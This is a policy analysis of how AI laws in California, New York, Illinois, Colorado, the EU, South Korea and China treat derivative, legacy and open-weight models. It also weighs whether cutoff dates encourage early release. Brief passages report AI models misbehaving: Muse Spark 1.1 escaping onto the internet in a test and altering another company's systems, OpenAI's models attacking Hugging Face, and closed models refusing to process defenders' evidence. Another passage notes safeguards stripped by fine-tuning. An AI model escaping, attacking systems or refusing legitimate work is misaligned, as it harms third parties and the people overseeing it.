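The rule for outsiders is less clear. If someone downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^24, the result is arguably a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But California and New York define a frontier developer by how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use", and this person has used only a hundredth of the threshold, so they are probably not a frontier developer and have no duties. Illinois's wording is looser, but the outcome is likely the same.

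On that reading, a model can cross the threshold without anyone becoming responsible for it. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself. EU rules have a similar gap for modifications that use less than a third of the original compute.

### When do the Illinois duties begin?

Law firms disagree about which parts of Illinois's frontier AI law take effect in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audits in January 2028. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections in 2028 as well. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures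 Act* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026 and says only that many of the substantive duties begin in 2028.

Everything in the Illinois act probably starts in 2027 except the framework and the audits, which start in 2028. The General Assembly set no later date for transparency reports, incident reports or whistleblower protections, and a duty without its own date normally starts when the act does.

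Shumaker's date is easier to understand for transparency reports, because a large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its safety framework, and Illinois doesn't require that framework until 2028. But the large companies already need a framework in California, so they can summarise the assessments made under that one. It would be unwise to rely on a law firm's table and wait until 2028, since a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

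### California's training-data law reaches back to 2022

California also has a law, AB 2013, that covers systems already released. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, a copy of the main provision, sets 1 January 2026 as the first deadline and covers systems and services released on or after 1 January 2022. A chatbot launched in 2023 therefore needed a summary by the start of 2026, even if its developer had never updated it.

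AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers far more models than SB 53. The developer of a public chatbot built on the 8-billion-parameter model must post a summary, whether the chatbot is free or paid.

A system released in 2021 is exempt until its developer releases a substantial modification. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, substantial modifications include new versions and other updates that materially change what the system does. The legislature expressly included the results of retraining and fine-tuning.

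AB 2013 can apply to derivatives because its definition of "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. An outsider who fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical text and offers it to the public could have to provide a summary of the training data, even if the fine-tuning cost $54. The EU would not require this of the same person. It is less clear how the fine-tuner should describe the original model's data if the original developer never disclosed it.

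It is also unclear whether systems that companies withdrew before 2026 need a summary. The more natural reading is that a chatbot that closed in 2024 does not, because the legislature tied the duty to making systems available to Californians. Read literally, though, the January 2026 deadline could cover every system released since 2022.

Although AB 2013 reaches back four years, it probably isn't retroactive in the sense courts use, because it only requires developers to write a summary now. The state also gave more than a year's notice. A developer that had already deleted its records would have a stronger complaint, though California requires only a high-level summary.

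The AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret. If that argument succeeds, it may apply most strongly to older systems, because their developers chose and combined the data before any law required disclosure.

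On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. The Knight Institute at Columbia University was among those who filed briefs, and its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems.

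The appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California can enforce the law for now. xAI is asking the court to stop enforcement only against itself, so a win for xAI is unlikely to remove other developers' duties straight away.

### How SB 1047 would have divided responsibility for derivatives

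None of the three frontier laws has rules specifically for derivatives. California nearly adopted some in 2024 with the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened experts to propose another approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that eventually followed.

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. An outsider who fine-tuned one became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At the chip price assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $34 million.

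Unlike the EU's one-third test, the compute limit was fixed, so outsiders would have become responsible for proportionally smaller changes as models grew. The limit equaled 30% of the original training compute for a model that had only just reached 10^26 FLOP, but would have been only 3% for one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

Below the limit, much of the responsibility stayed with the original developer. Before training, the developer had to plan how to test whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing such harm, and it could not release the model if the risk from derivatives was unreasonable.

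The duties after release were narrower. The developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, and had to report safety incidents only for the original model and those derivatives. So a company that published its weights would have had to think hard about other people's modifications before release, but would not have had to find and shut down their copies.

This division would have dealt with a weakness in the EU's compute test, which doesn't cover people who only remove a model's safeguards. SB 1047 expressly treated removing safeguards as a modification that the original developer had to consider before release. The argument for this is that only the original developer can test the model before strangers have it, though opponents can argue that a developer can't foresee everything strangers will do.

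The bill had at least one apparent drafting mistake. An unmodified copy of a model counted as a derivative, but a fine-tuned copy below the compute limit counted only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a model fine-tuned for $54 wasn't a derivative. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, since cheap fine-tuning was one way a model could become more dangerous.

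### Colorado goes by the date of the decision

Colorado regulates the use of AI in decisions about people, regardless of the model's size. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law covers consequential decisions, which are decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It applies to those made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it.

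The age of the system therefore makes no difference. Suppose an employer in Denver has used the same CV-screening tool since 2024. If the tool materially influences a rejection on 30 December 2026, the new law doesn't apply. If it does so on 4 January 2027, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language, and the applicant can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. In the EU, the same tool could stay outside the high-risk rules permanently if its design never changed.

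From January 2027, the tool's developer must also give the employer technical documentation, including the categories of training data and the tool's known limitations, and notify the employer of material updates. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions no exemption for systems already in use.

Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the developer or employer 60 days to fix it before suing. A vendor that hasn't finished documenting an old tool by January could use this time to catch up, although the duty would already apply.

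### What a federal law could change

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. If it passes one, that law could override some or all of these state duties. The California Legislature specified in SB 53 that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The states have also prepared for federal rules that do not preempt their laws. California and New York can let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

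For a deployed model, the main thing to check in a federal bill is whether it ends state duties before equivalent federal ones begin. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no new federal duties for frontier developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove its own version of the ban. A bill with federal duties could have a similar effect on older models if it overrode state law at once but covered only models released after it passed, because nobody would then have to report an incident involving a 2025 model.

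The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Whether a bill like this covers a 2025 model that is still on sale also depends on whether "deploying" includes continuing to sell access or means only the first release.

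### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its promulgation. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI and must label its output. The act has no general exemption for products already on sale, so a chatbot launched in 2023 had to comply from the same date as a new one.

The government has delayed the fines instead. It promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could come in late January 2027. In the terms used for the EU, the act is past its application date but not its enforcement date. The fines are also small, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The act has extra safety duties for the most advanced systems, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, so later training counts toward the threshold there too.

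China announced its labelling rules in March 2025 and applied them to both existing and new services from 1 September that year. Providers of AI services must add visible labels to realistic or potentially misleading content, and hidden labels to each file's metadata.

China's rules can also affect content made before the rules took effect. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for hidden labels and other signs of AI. Someone who generated a picture in 2024 and posts it in 2026 should therefore declare it, even though the generator was not required to label it at the time.

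South Korea is giving companies time to comply by holding off on fines, while China gave them time before the duty took effect. Neither country's rules depend on when a company released the model inside the product.

### One model under seven laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and launched it worldwide in May 2025. The model generates text and images. In March 2027 the company releases an update that counts as a substantial modification under its own safety framework. The table assumes that these laws don't change before then and that the company offers the model in all of these places.

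| Law | The 2025 version | The March 2027 update |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and incident reports since January 2026, but no transparency report | Transparency report by release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports and disclosure statement from January 2027 | Transparency report by release |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Incident reports and disclosure statement from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Transparency report by release, on the better reading |
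| California, AB 2013 | Training-data summary by 1 January 2026 | Summary covering the update before release |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered only if it materially influences decisions such as hiring, from January 2027 | In that case, notice of material changes to business customers |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | User notices and labels since January 2026, with fines delayed for at least a year | Same duties, and the added training counts towards 10^26 FLOP |
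| China, labelling rules | Labels since September 2025 | Same duties |

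## Dealing with weights that cannot be called back

A law can require a lot of the developer of a closed model, because the developer can change the model or switch it off. Khawam (2026) describes an extreme case in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The developer of an open-weight model can't disable it for everyone, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the developer or a government later decides.

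### What a developer gives up at release

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy can pass it on without Meta knowing.

Meta can publish a corrected version, but it can't install that version on other people's computers. If someone asks a closed model for help with a weapon, the developer can detect the request and block the account, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers.

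Built-in safeguards help only a little, since anyone with the weights can remove them with further training. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this sometimes takes only minutes. He cites a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. He doesn't say whether the answer would have worked.

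Dangers can also appear long after release, as users find better prompts, fine-tune the model on new data, or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. The developer can add a filter the same day if the model is closed, but can do little more than warn people if the weights are open. Even the technology industry's main defence of open models, the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

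Released weights cannot be recalled, so the developer's best chance to prevent harm comes before release. In the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually. They also expect safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them through fine-tuning. But practice varies widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and such a standard would come too late for models already released.

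### Who can still act

The original developer still has the weights, so it can test them, document them and publish warnings. It can also look for public signs of misuse. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching forums, software repositories and known malware. These measures do not give the developer control over existing copies.

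If a startup has closed and nobody has taken it over, there may be no one left to write the documents. Developers abroad may ignore the rules. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab could find a public training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. The EU can fine a foreign company, but the fine is hard to collect if the company has no assets or paying customers in Europe. EU law deals with this for ordinary goods by giving duties to the importer, and the AI Act does the same for high-risk systems but not for models.

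Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, put a warning on its page or require users to log in before downloading. But someone with a copy can upload it again under another name or share it through a site in another country. A host also can't examine every model it stores for hidden dangers. Under the AI Act, the host isn't the model's provider, and a third party who re-uploads an unchanged copy probably isn't either. The EU's Digital Services Act can make a host liable if it knowingly leaves illegal content online, but it is far from settled whether weights that breach the AI Act count as illegal content.

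Cloud companies matter most for large models. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so running it requires at least eleven Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most people would have to rent. But quantising the model to four bits per parameter shrinks it to about 200 gigabytes, which fits on three chips, and small models run on a laptop. A cloud company that only rents out machines usually doesn't know which model a customer is running, and could find out only by inspecting the customer's work.

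The company that deploys a model in a product has the most practical control because it runs the copy. It can filter requests, keep logs and replace the model if someone finds a serious flaw. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that a company that hosts its own model takes over patching, monitoring and incident response. However, that company may know little about how the developer trained the model. Relying on whoever runs the model also fails when that is a criminal group, which won't filter its own requests.

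The remaining legal option is to punish end users for what they do with a model. This works when the user can be identified and the harm is visible, but usually only after the harm is done.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU asks less of some open-weight developers than of closed ones. Providers of general-purpose models that qualify as open source don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the models. Those outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

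Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A provider may ask for credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. But a provider loses the exemption if its licence allows only research use, bans redistribution, or requires very large companies or particular commercial users to get a separate licence.

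Anyone can download the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both from 2026, but their licences differ. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which requires companies that earn a lot from reselling access to get a separate agreement, so the model probably fails the EU's licence test. According to ComplexDiscovery, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

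The provider also can't charge for the model, even indirectly. The European Commission counts it as payment if the model is available only on the provider's own website and that site shows paid advertisements, or if users must hand over personal data for anything other than security. The provider can still sell optional support or a premium version. Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

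The EU justifies the exemption by citing the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and the transparency that comes with publishing them. This is a reasonable argument for exempting developers from documentation requirements, since outsiders can examine the model themselves. It is a weaker argument for exempting them from appointing a representative, because an authority may struggle to contact a foreign developer that has given up control of its model.

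None of this relief applies to systemic-risk models. A provider can lose it after release, because the Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider. If a developer releases an open model in 2026 with only a copyright policy and a summary, and the Commission designates it in 2028, the developer must then document the model and reduce its risks, even though thousands of people may already have copies.

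### What an order to withdraw or recall a model can achieve

The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The AI Office may first start a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that ignores a formal request risks the same fines it would face for other breaches.

The Commission can demand measures to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk. For this evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. If the weights are open, the experts can download the model. The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the Commission requests a withdrawal or recall, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

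The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions make sense for models too. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting back or disabling what people already have. A provider of open weights can stop supplying a model from its own download page, but it can't recall the copies people already have. An honest attempt may be enough, because both definitions cover measures "aiming" at the result.

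Deleting the official copy of an open-weight model usually leaves other copies in circulation, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the huge image collection its training data came from included links to child sexual abuse material. The company Runway deleted the model's official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, without explaining why. Other people still had the model, and a replacement copy soon appeared on the same site.

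Withdrawing a model can still reduce its use. Businesses that care about the law will probably stop using it, and casual users will find it harder to get. The provider can ask large hosting sites to remove other copies and tell known customers to switch. But the Commission can address a request under Article 93 only to providers, so it can't use that article to order Hugging Face or a cloud company to act.

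It is also unclear whether the Commission could use this power against a legacy model before August 2027. Article 111(3) gives providers more time to meet their obligations but doesn't mention the Commission's powers.

### Llama 3.1 405B in August 2027

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, more than a year before the EU cutoff. Its licence didn't exclude European users, unlike the licence for some Llama 3.2 models released two months later, so the model almost certainly reached the EU market that day. Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

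Meta therefore can't use the open-source exemption. The model would also fail the licence test, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it. Meta has to meet both the ordinary and the systemic-risk duties by 2 August 2027.

| Duty | What Meta can do | What no one can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Write it and post it next to the download | Get it to everyone who has a copy |
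| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Publish both and justify any gaps | Remove a publisher's articles from existing copies |
| Evaluation | Test the original weights | Test every derivative |
| Risk reduction | Release a safer version, offer filters and warn users | Make people install the new version or keep the filters |
| Incident reports | Report the incidents it learns about | See all misuse on private computers |
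| Cybersecurity | Protect its own computers | Protect public weights from theft |

The last duty has mostly lost its purpose. Samwald and colleagues end it once the weights are public and also lift it for any model less capable than one people can already download. Each strong open release can therefore reduce the protection that developers of weaker closed models must provide. Meta declined to sign the code, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), so it will have to show the AI Office that its own measures are adequate.

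Meta also has to notify the European Commission, and it can use the notification to seek an exemption from the heavier duties. A provider can argue there that a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission makes that comparison at the time of notification, not release. If Meta notifies in summer 2027, the Commission will compare a three-year-old model with the best of 2027, so Meta should have a strong case. If the Commission accepts the argument, Meta will have only the ordinary duties from then on.

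The rules mostly don't cover derivatives. Almost no outsider who fine-tunes this model will become its provider, because passing the one-third test would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around $14 million at the chip price assumed earlier.

Meta could also delete its download page before August 2027. Article 111(3), read literally, would still apply, because it covers every model placed on the market before the cutoff. The Commission also counts use as part of a model's lifecycle. But a company could argue that it has nothing left to document once it stops supplying the model. If that argument succeeded, the public would lose the summary and the most obvious place for warnings, while people kept using copies from other sites.

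### How the White House treats open models already released

The Trump administration has left released open models alone. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release. Officials finished the programme's framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

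The known details of the framework come from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. The framework also expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Even then, a programme that reviews models before release would not affect Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K3, which have already been released.

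MacCarthy objects that the choice to publish weights shouldn't decide whether a model gets tested. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have put that model outside the framework.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In September 2026, Lawfare reported that an order on host liability was still under consideration. Unlike the framework, such an order could cover models already public, because hosting is a continuing activity.

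Industry groups are lobbying against restrictions. In December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### How much older open models still matter

Download counts don't reliably show how many people use an older model. They miss private copies, and one company's automated systems can download the same file thousands of times. Meta said in March 2025 that Llama models had passed a billion downloads, and had counted more than 85,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by late 2024. These figures show how widely the models had spread, but not how many people still use the 2024 versions. Just Security reports that Chinese models are now ahead of American ones in Hugging Face downloads. In future, more legacy models will therefore have providers outside both the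 EU and the US.

In late July 2026, the open model Kimi K3 scored 57 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the best closed model, according to ComplexDiscovery. The best open model in June had scored 51. Companies have released stronger closed models since July, so the gap may have widened.

Older open models matter less as a source of danger once newer ones are available. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack has little reason to choose a Llama model from 2024 if they can get Kimi K3. Older models probably matter more in ordinary products, where companies keep them because they are cheap and familiar. But Kimi K3 will be a legacy model under the next law, and ignoring it will be much harder to justify if someone discovers a serious danger in it.

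### Should the law leave released models alone?

People who want to leave released models alone argue that restrictions would mainly take them from law-abiding users such as startups and researchers, because criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies. Just Security makes a similar point about export controls, which could force developers to check users' identities. It argues that these checks would destroy open access without doing much about risks abroad.

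A ban on open models could also hurt people who defend computer systems. Hugging Face said it had used an open Chinese model to help contain a July attack on its systems by OpenAI's models, because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. The incident doesn't show that openness helps defenders overall, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the claim that it reliably does.

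MacCarthy replies that the law can reach the places where most people get and run models. If a model failed a safety assessment, the US could order Hugging Face and the big cloud companies to stop offering it. Some people would still find copies, as they do with other illegal material, but ordinary companies would avoid them. He accepts that US law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with this.

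His argument works better for large models than for small ones. A ban enforced through cloud companies could make a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, hard to run without attracting attention, but it would do little about a model that fits on a laptop. The ban would also become less effective as chips improve and people find ways to shrink large models.

The two sides are closer than the word "ban" suggests. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, and Amodei calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights, argues that the two sides really disagree about when a risk is serious enough to limit a release, and whether limits would make people safer or just give more power to the biggest labs.

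It is probably right to leave the weights of most older models alone, because better models are freely available and removing the old ones would achieve little. Duties on hosts make more sense when someone has identified a specific danger, since a host can act on a warning about one model much more easily than it can inspect every model. The case for duties on deployers is stronger, because a bank that runs a 2024 model in customer service can log what the model does and replace it after a public warning, even if the developer closed years ago.

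## Testing whether a cutoff date makes developers release early

There is little sign that any large AI developer has released a model early to beat a cutoff date, although such dates give developers a reason to. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU's cutoff of 2 August 2025, when launching six days sooner would have guaranteed it the 2027 compliance deadline. Early release is still a reasonable concern, because truck buyers and forest owners have rushed to beat environmental rules. The evidence on AI is also limited to a few dates and about a dozen developers.

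### When does early release pay?

A developer gains from releasing early if:

compliance costs avoided + delay avoided > losses from a less finished product + extra legal exposure + damage to reputation

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in October 2025. It could launch in July, before the cutoff, by skipping the last round of testing and fine-tuning. Complying with the new rules would cost $2 million up front, for documents, evaluations and a training-data summary, plus $1 million for each year the model is on the market. The compliance work would also delay the October launch by a few weeks, costing $1 million in sales.

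Launching in July would cost the company $4.5 million: $3 million in lost business because the product is less finished, $1 million in expected legal costs, and $500,000 in damage to its reputation. These amounts are invented, and the calculation leaves out interest.

| Time on the market | Saving with a permanent exemption | Saving with a two-year grace period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4 million | $4 million |
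| 2 years | $5 million | $5 million |
| 5 years | $8 million | $3 million |

Releasing a model early is profitable if it saves the company more than $4.5 million. For a model that lasts five years, the company gains $3.5 million if the exemption is permanent but loses $1.5 million if there is only a grace period, because it still has to pay the $2 million up-front cost when the period ends.

A grace period is worth most to a company that retires its model just before the period ends, because the company then never has to comply for that model. This assumes that retiring a model ends the duty to comply, which is uncertain in the EU. If the duty continues, the saving on the two-year model falls to $3 million and early release no longer pays.

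### Short lives, updates and open weights

Newer models soon overtake leading ones. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 after less than four months, and Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after about ten weeks. Companies often keep selling the older version for a while, but an exemption for it benefits them little if most customers soon stop using it.

The successor has to comply from its release, so the company will need lawyers, record-keeping and a copyright policy within months anyway. Releasing one model early only postpones that spending. If that spending is half of the $2 million up-front cost, the saving on a one-year model drops from $4 million to $3 million.

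The European Commission counts updates as the same model, which restores much of the incentive to release early. Suppose the company ships its first update after six months. Launching in July would save it $5 million if updates keep the old deadline for two years, but only $3.5 million if that first update counted as a new model.

The Commission's approach also makes early release less costly. The company can release an unfinished version in July, add the missing improvements in October, and still keep the 2027 deadline. If this halves the $3 million in lost business, early release costs $3 million in total and is worthwhile even for a model that lasts one year.

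The company may not need a public launch. Supplying one paying customer in the EU in July would be enough, and would hardly risk the company's reputation. This is probably the easiest way to get in before the cutoff, and outsiders would have trouble spotting it.

Open weights increase the risks of early release more for the public than for the developer. If the developer skips two months of testing and then finds a dangerous flaw, it can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. It bears only a small part of any harm this causes, so it may have reason to release early even when that is bad for the public.

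The EU's open-source exemption gives developers of qualifying open models less reason to release before a cutoff, but systemic-risk models never qualify. Among developers of open models, those whose models could do the most damage therefore have the most to gain from releasing early.

### Trucks, woodpeckers and old power plants

Stricter US pollution standards for new truck engines took effect in 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency expected them to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck at first, while industry analysts and manufacturers expected $7,000 to $10,000. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) found that sales jumped just before the standards took effect and slumped afterwards.

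They predicted monthly US truck sales from 1991 to 2015 using the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season, then compared the predictions with actual sales. In the seven months before the standards took effect, which they date to July 2007, buyers bought about 4,000 to 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted. In the seven months after, buyers bought about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. Sales averaged 14,367 a month, so early buying added roughly 30%. The increase and the decrease were about the same size, which suggests that buyers mostly made planned purchases earlier.

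The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated increase ranges from about 2,200 to 7,400 trucks a month, depending on how many months the researchers treat as affected. Oil prices also rose 66% in 2007, and the researchers had no suitable comparison market, partly because Canada adopted the same standards at the same time.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong effect for the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. They suggest that buyers rushed to purchase trucks before the 2007 standards because these were the most expensive and required technology that trucking firms didn't know or trust. But Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production in the US and Canada rose by 20–23% in the six months before the 2002 deadline.

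Not everyone agrees that truck buyers purchase early to avoid new standards. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022) reports that the research group ERM found no evidence of early buying before four sets of standards, including those of 2007. An industry analyst dismissed that conclusion as nonsense.

Forest owners in North Carolina had a different reason to act early. The US Endangered Species Act bans damage to a protected species' habitat, but owners can cut down their trees if no such species lives there yet. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Cutting the pines before they were old enough to nest in kept the birds away.

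In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Lueck and Michael tested whether owners did this, using data on more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. They compared plots with many woodpecker colonies nearby to plots with few or none, allowing for the age, type and value of the trees.

Lueck and Michael estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being harvested during those years with no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171 colonies nearby. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners near only a few. The researchers think this difference probably comes from a few owners making large changes. For example, the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

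Lueck and Michael (2004) later found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area owners had to protect for each colony, and had started offering owners protection against further restrictions. That may explain the change, since owners had less to gain by cutting early.

List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimated in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* that the prospect of habitat protection also sped up land development by roughly a year.

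Rules that cover only new products can also lead people to keep old ones for longer. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the evidence, including Howard Gruenspecht's 1982 study of US car standards. Gruenspecht estimated that stricter standards for new cars from 1981 cut new-car sales by 2–5% over five years, because higher prices led people to keep their old cars.

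As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the stricter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower than without the standards.

Power plants last much longer than cars. Stavins describes one study that found environmental rules increased the age of US plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, though it mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions. He also explains that under US law, an old plant must meet the standards for new ones if its owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. Some owners therefore put off upgrades that would have made their plants more efficient.

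Rules for new products can still be worthwhile despite these side effects. In the Energy Institute at Haas' *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable?* (2022), four economists report on 65 million readings of vehicle pollution. New US vehicles' emissions of one group of pollutants had fallen by more than 99% in half a century, largely because of the standards. The economists estimate that the standards bring over ten dollars in benefits for each dollar of compliance costs, even though older vehicles now cause most of the pollution.

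### What carries over to AI?

Developers would probably move their launches by less than truck buyers moved their purchases, because a buyer can order a truck already in production, while a developer has to train the model first. A developer that wants to launch before a cutoff can save time only at the end, when it tests the model, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and fixes what the testers find. But the work it skips could be the part that matters most for safety.

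Compliance also adds proportionally less to the cost of the largest AI models than it did to the cost of trucks. The 2007 standards added roughly 3–10% to the price of a $100,000 truck. At the chip price assumed earlier, training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, so the hypothetical up-front compliance cost of $2 million is less than 1% of that. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples costs only about $800,000 to train, so compliance could be a much larger share of its developer's costs, although that developer's duties are lighter.

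The woodpecker study is the closest parallel for open weights. Old pines take decades to replace, and published weights can't be recalled at all. Landowners and developers both know their own plans and can act before the authorities have any power to stop them.

The tendency to keep old products probably matters little for the leading models, because customers want new ones. It matters more for exempt hiring tools, whose vendors are in much the same position as the owners of old power plants.

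### Releases around 2 August 2025

If AI developers behaved like truck buyers, they would have launched many models in July 2025 and few in August. The table lists the main releases over the summer. No leading developer launched a new flagship model in June.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI | Closed |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Open |
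| 21–31 July | Six Qwen3 models | Alibaba | Open |
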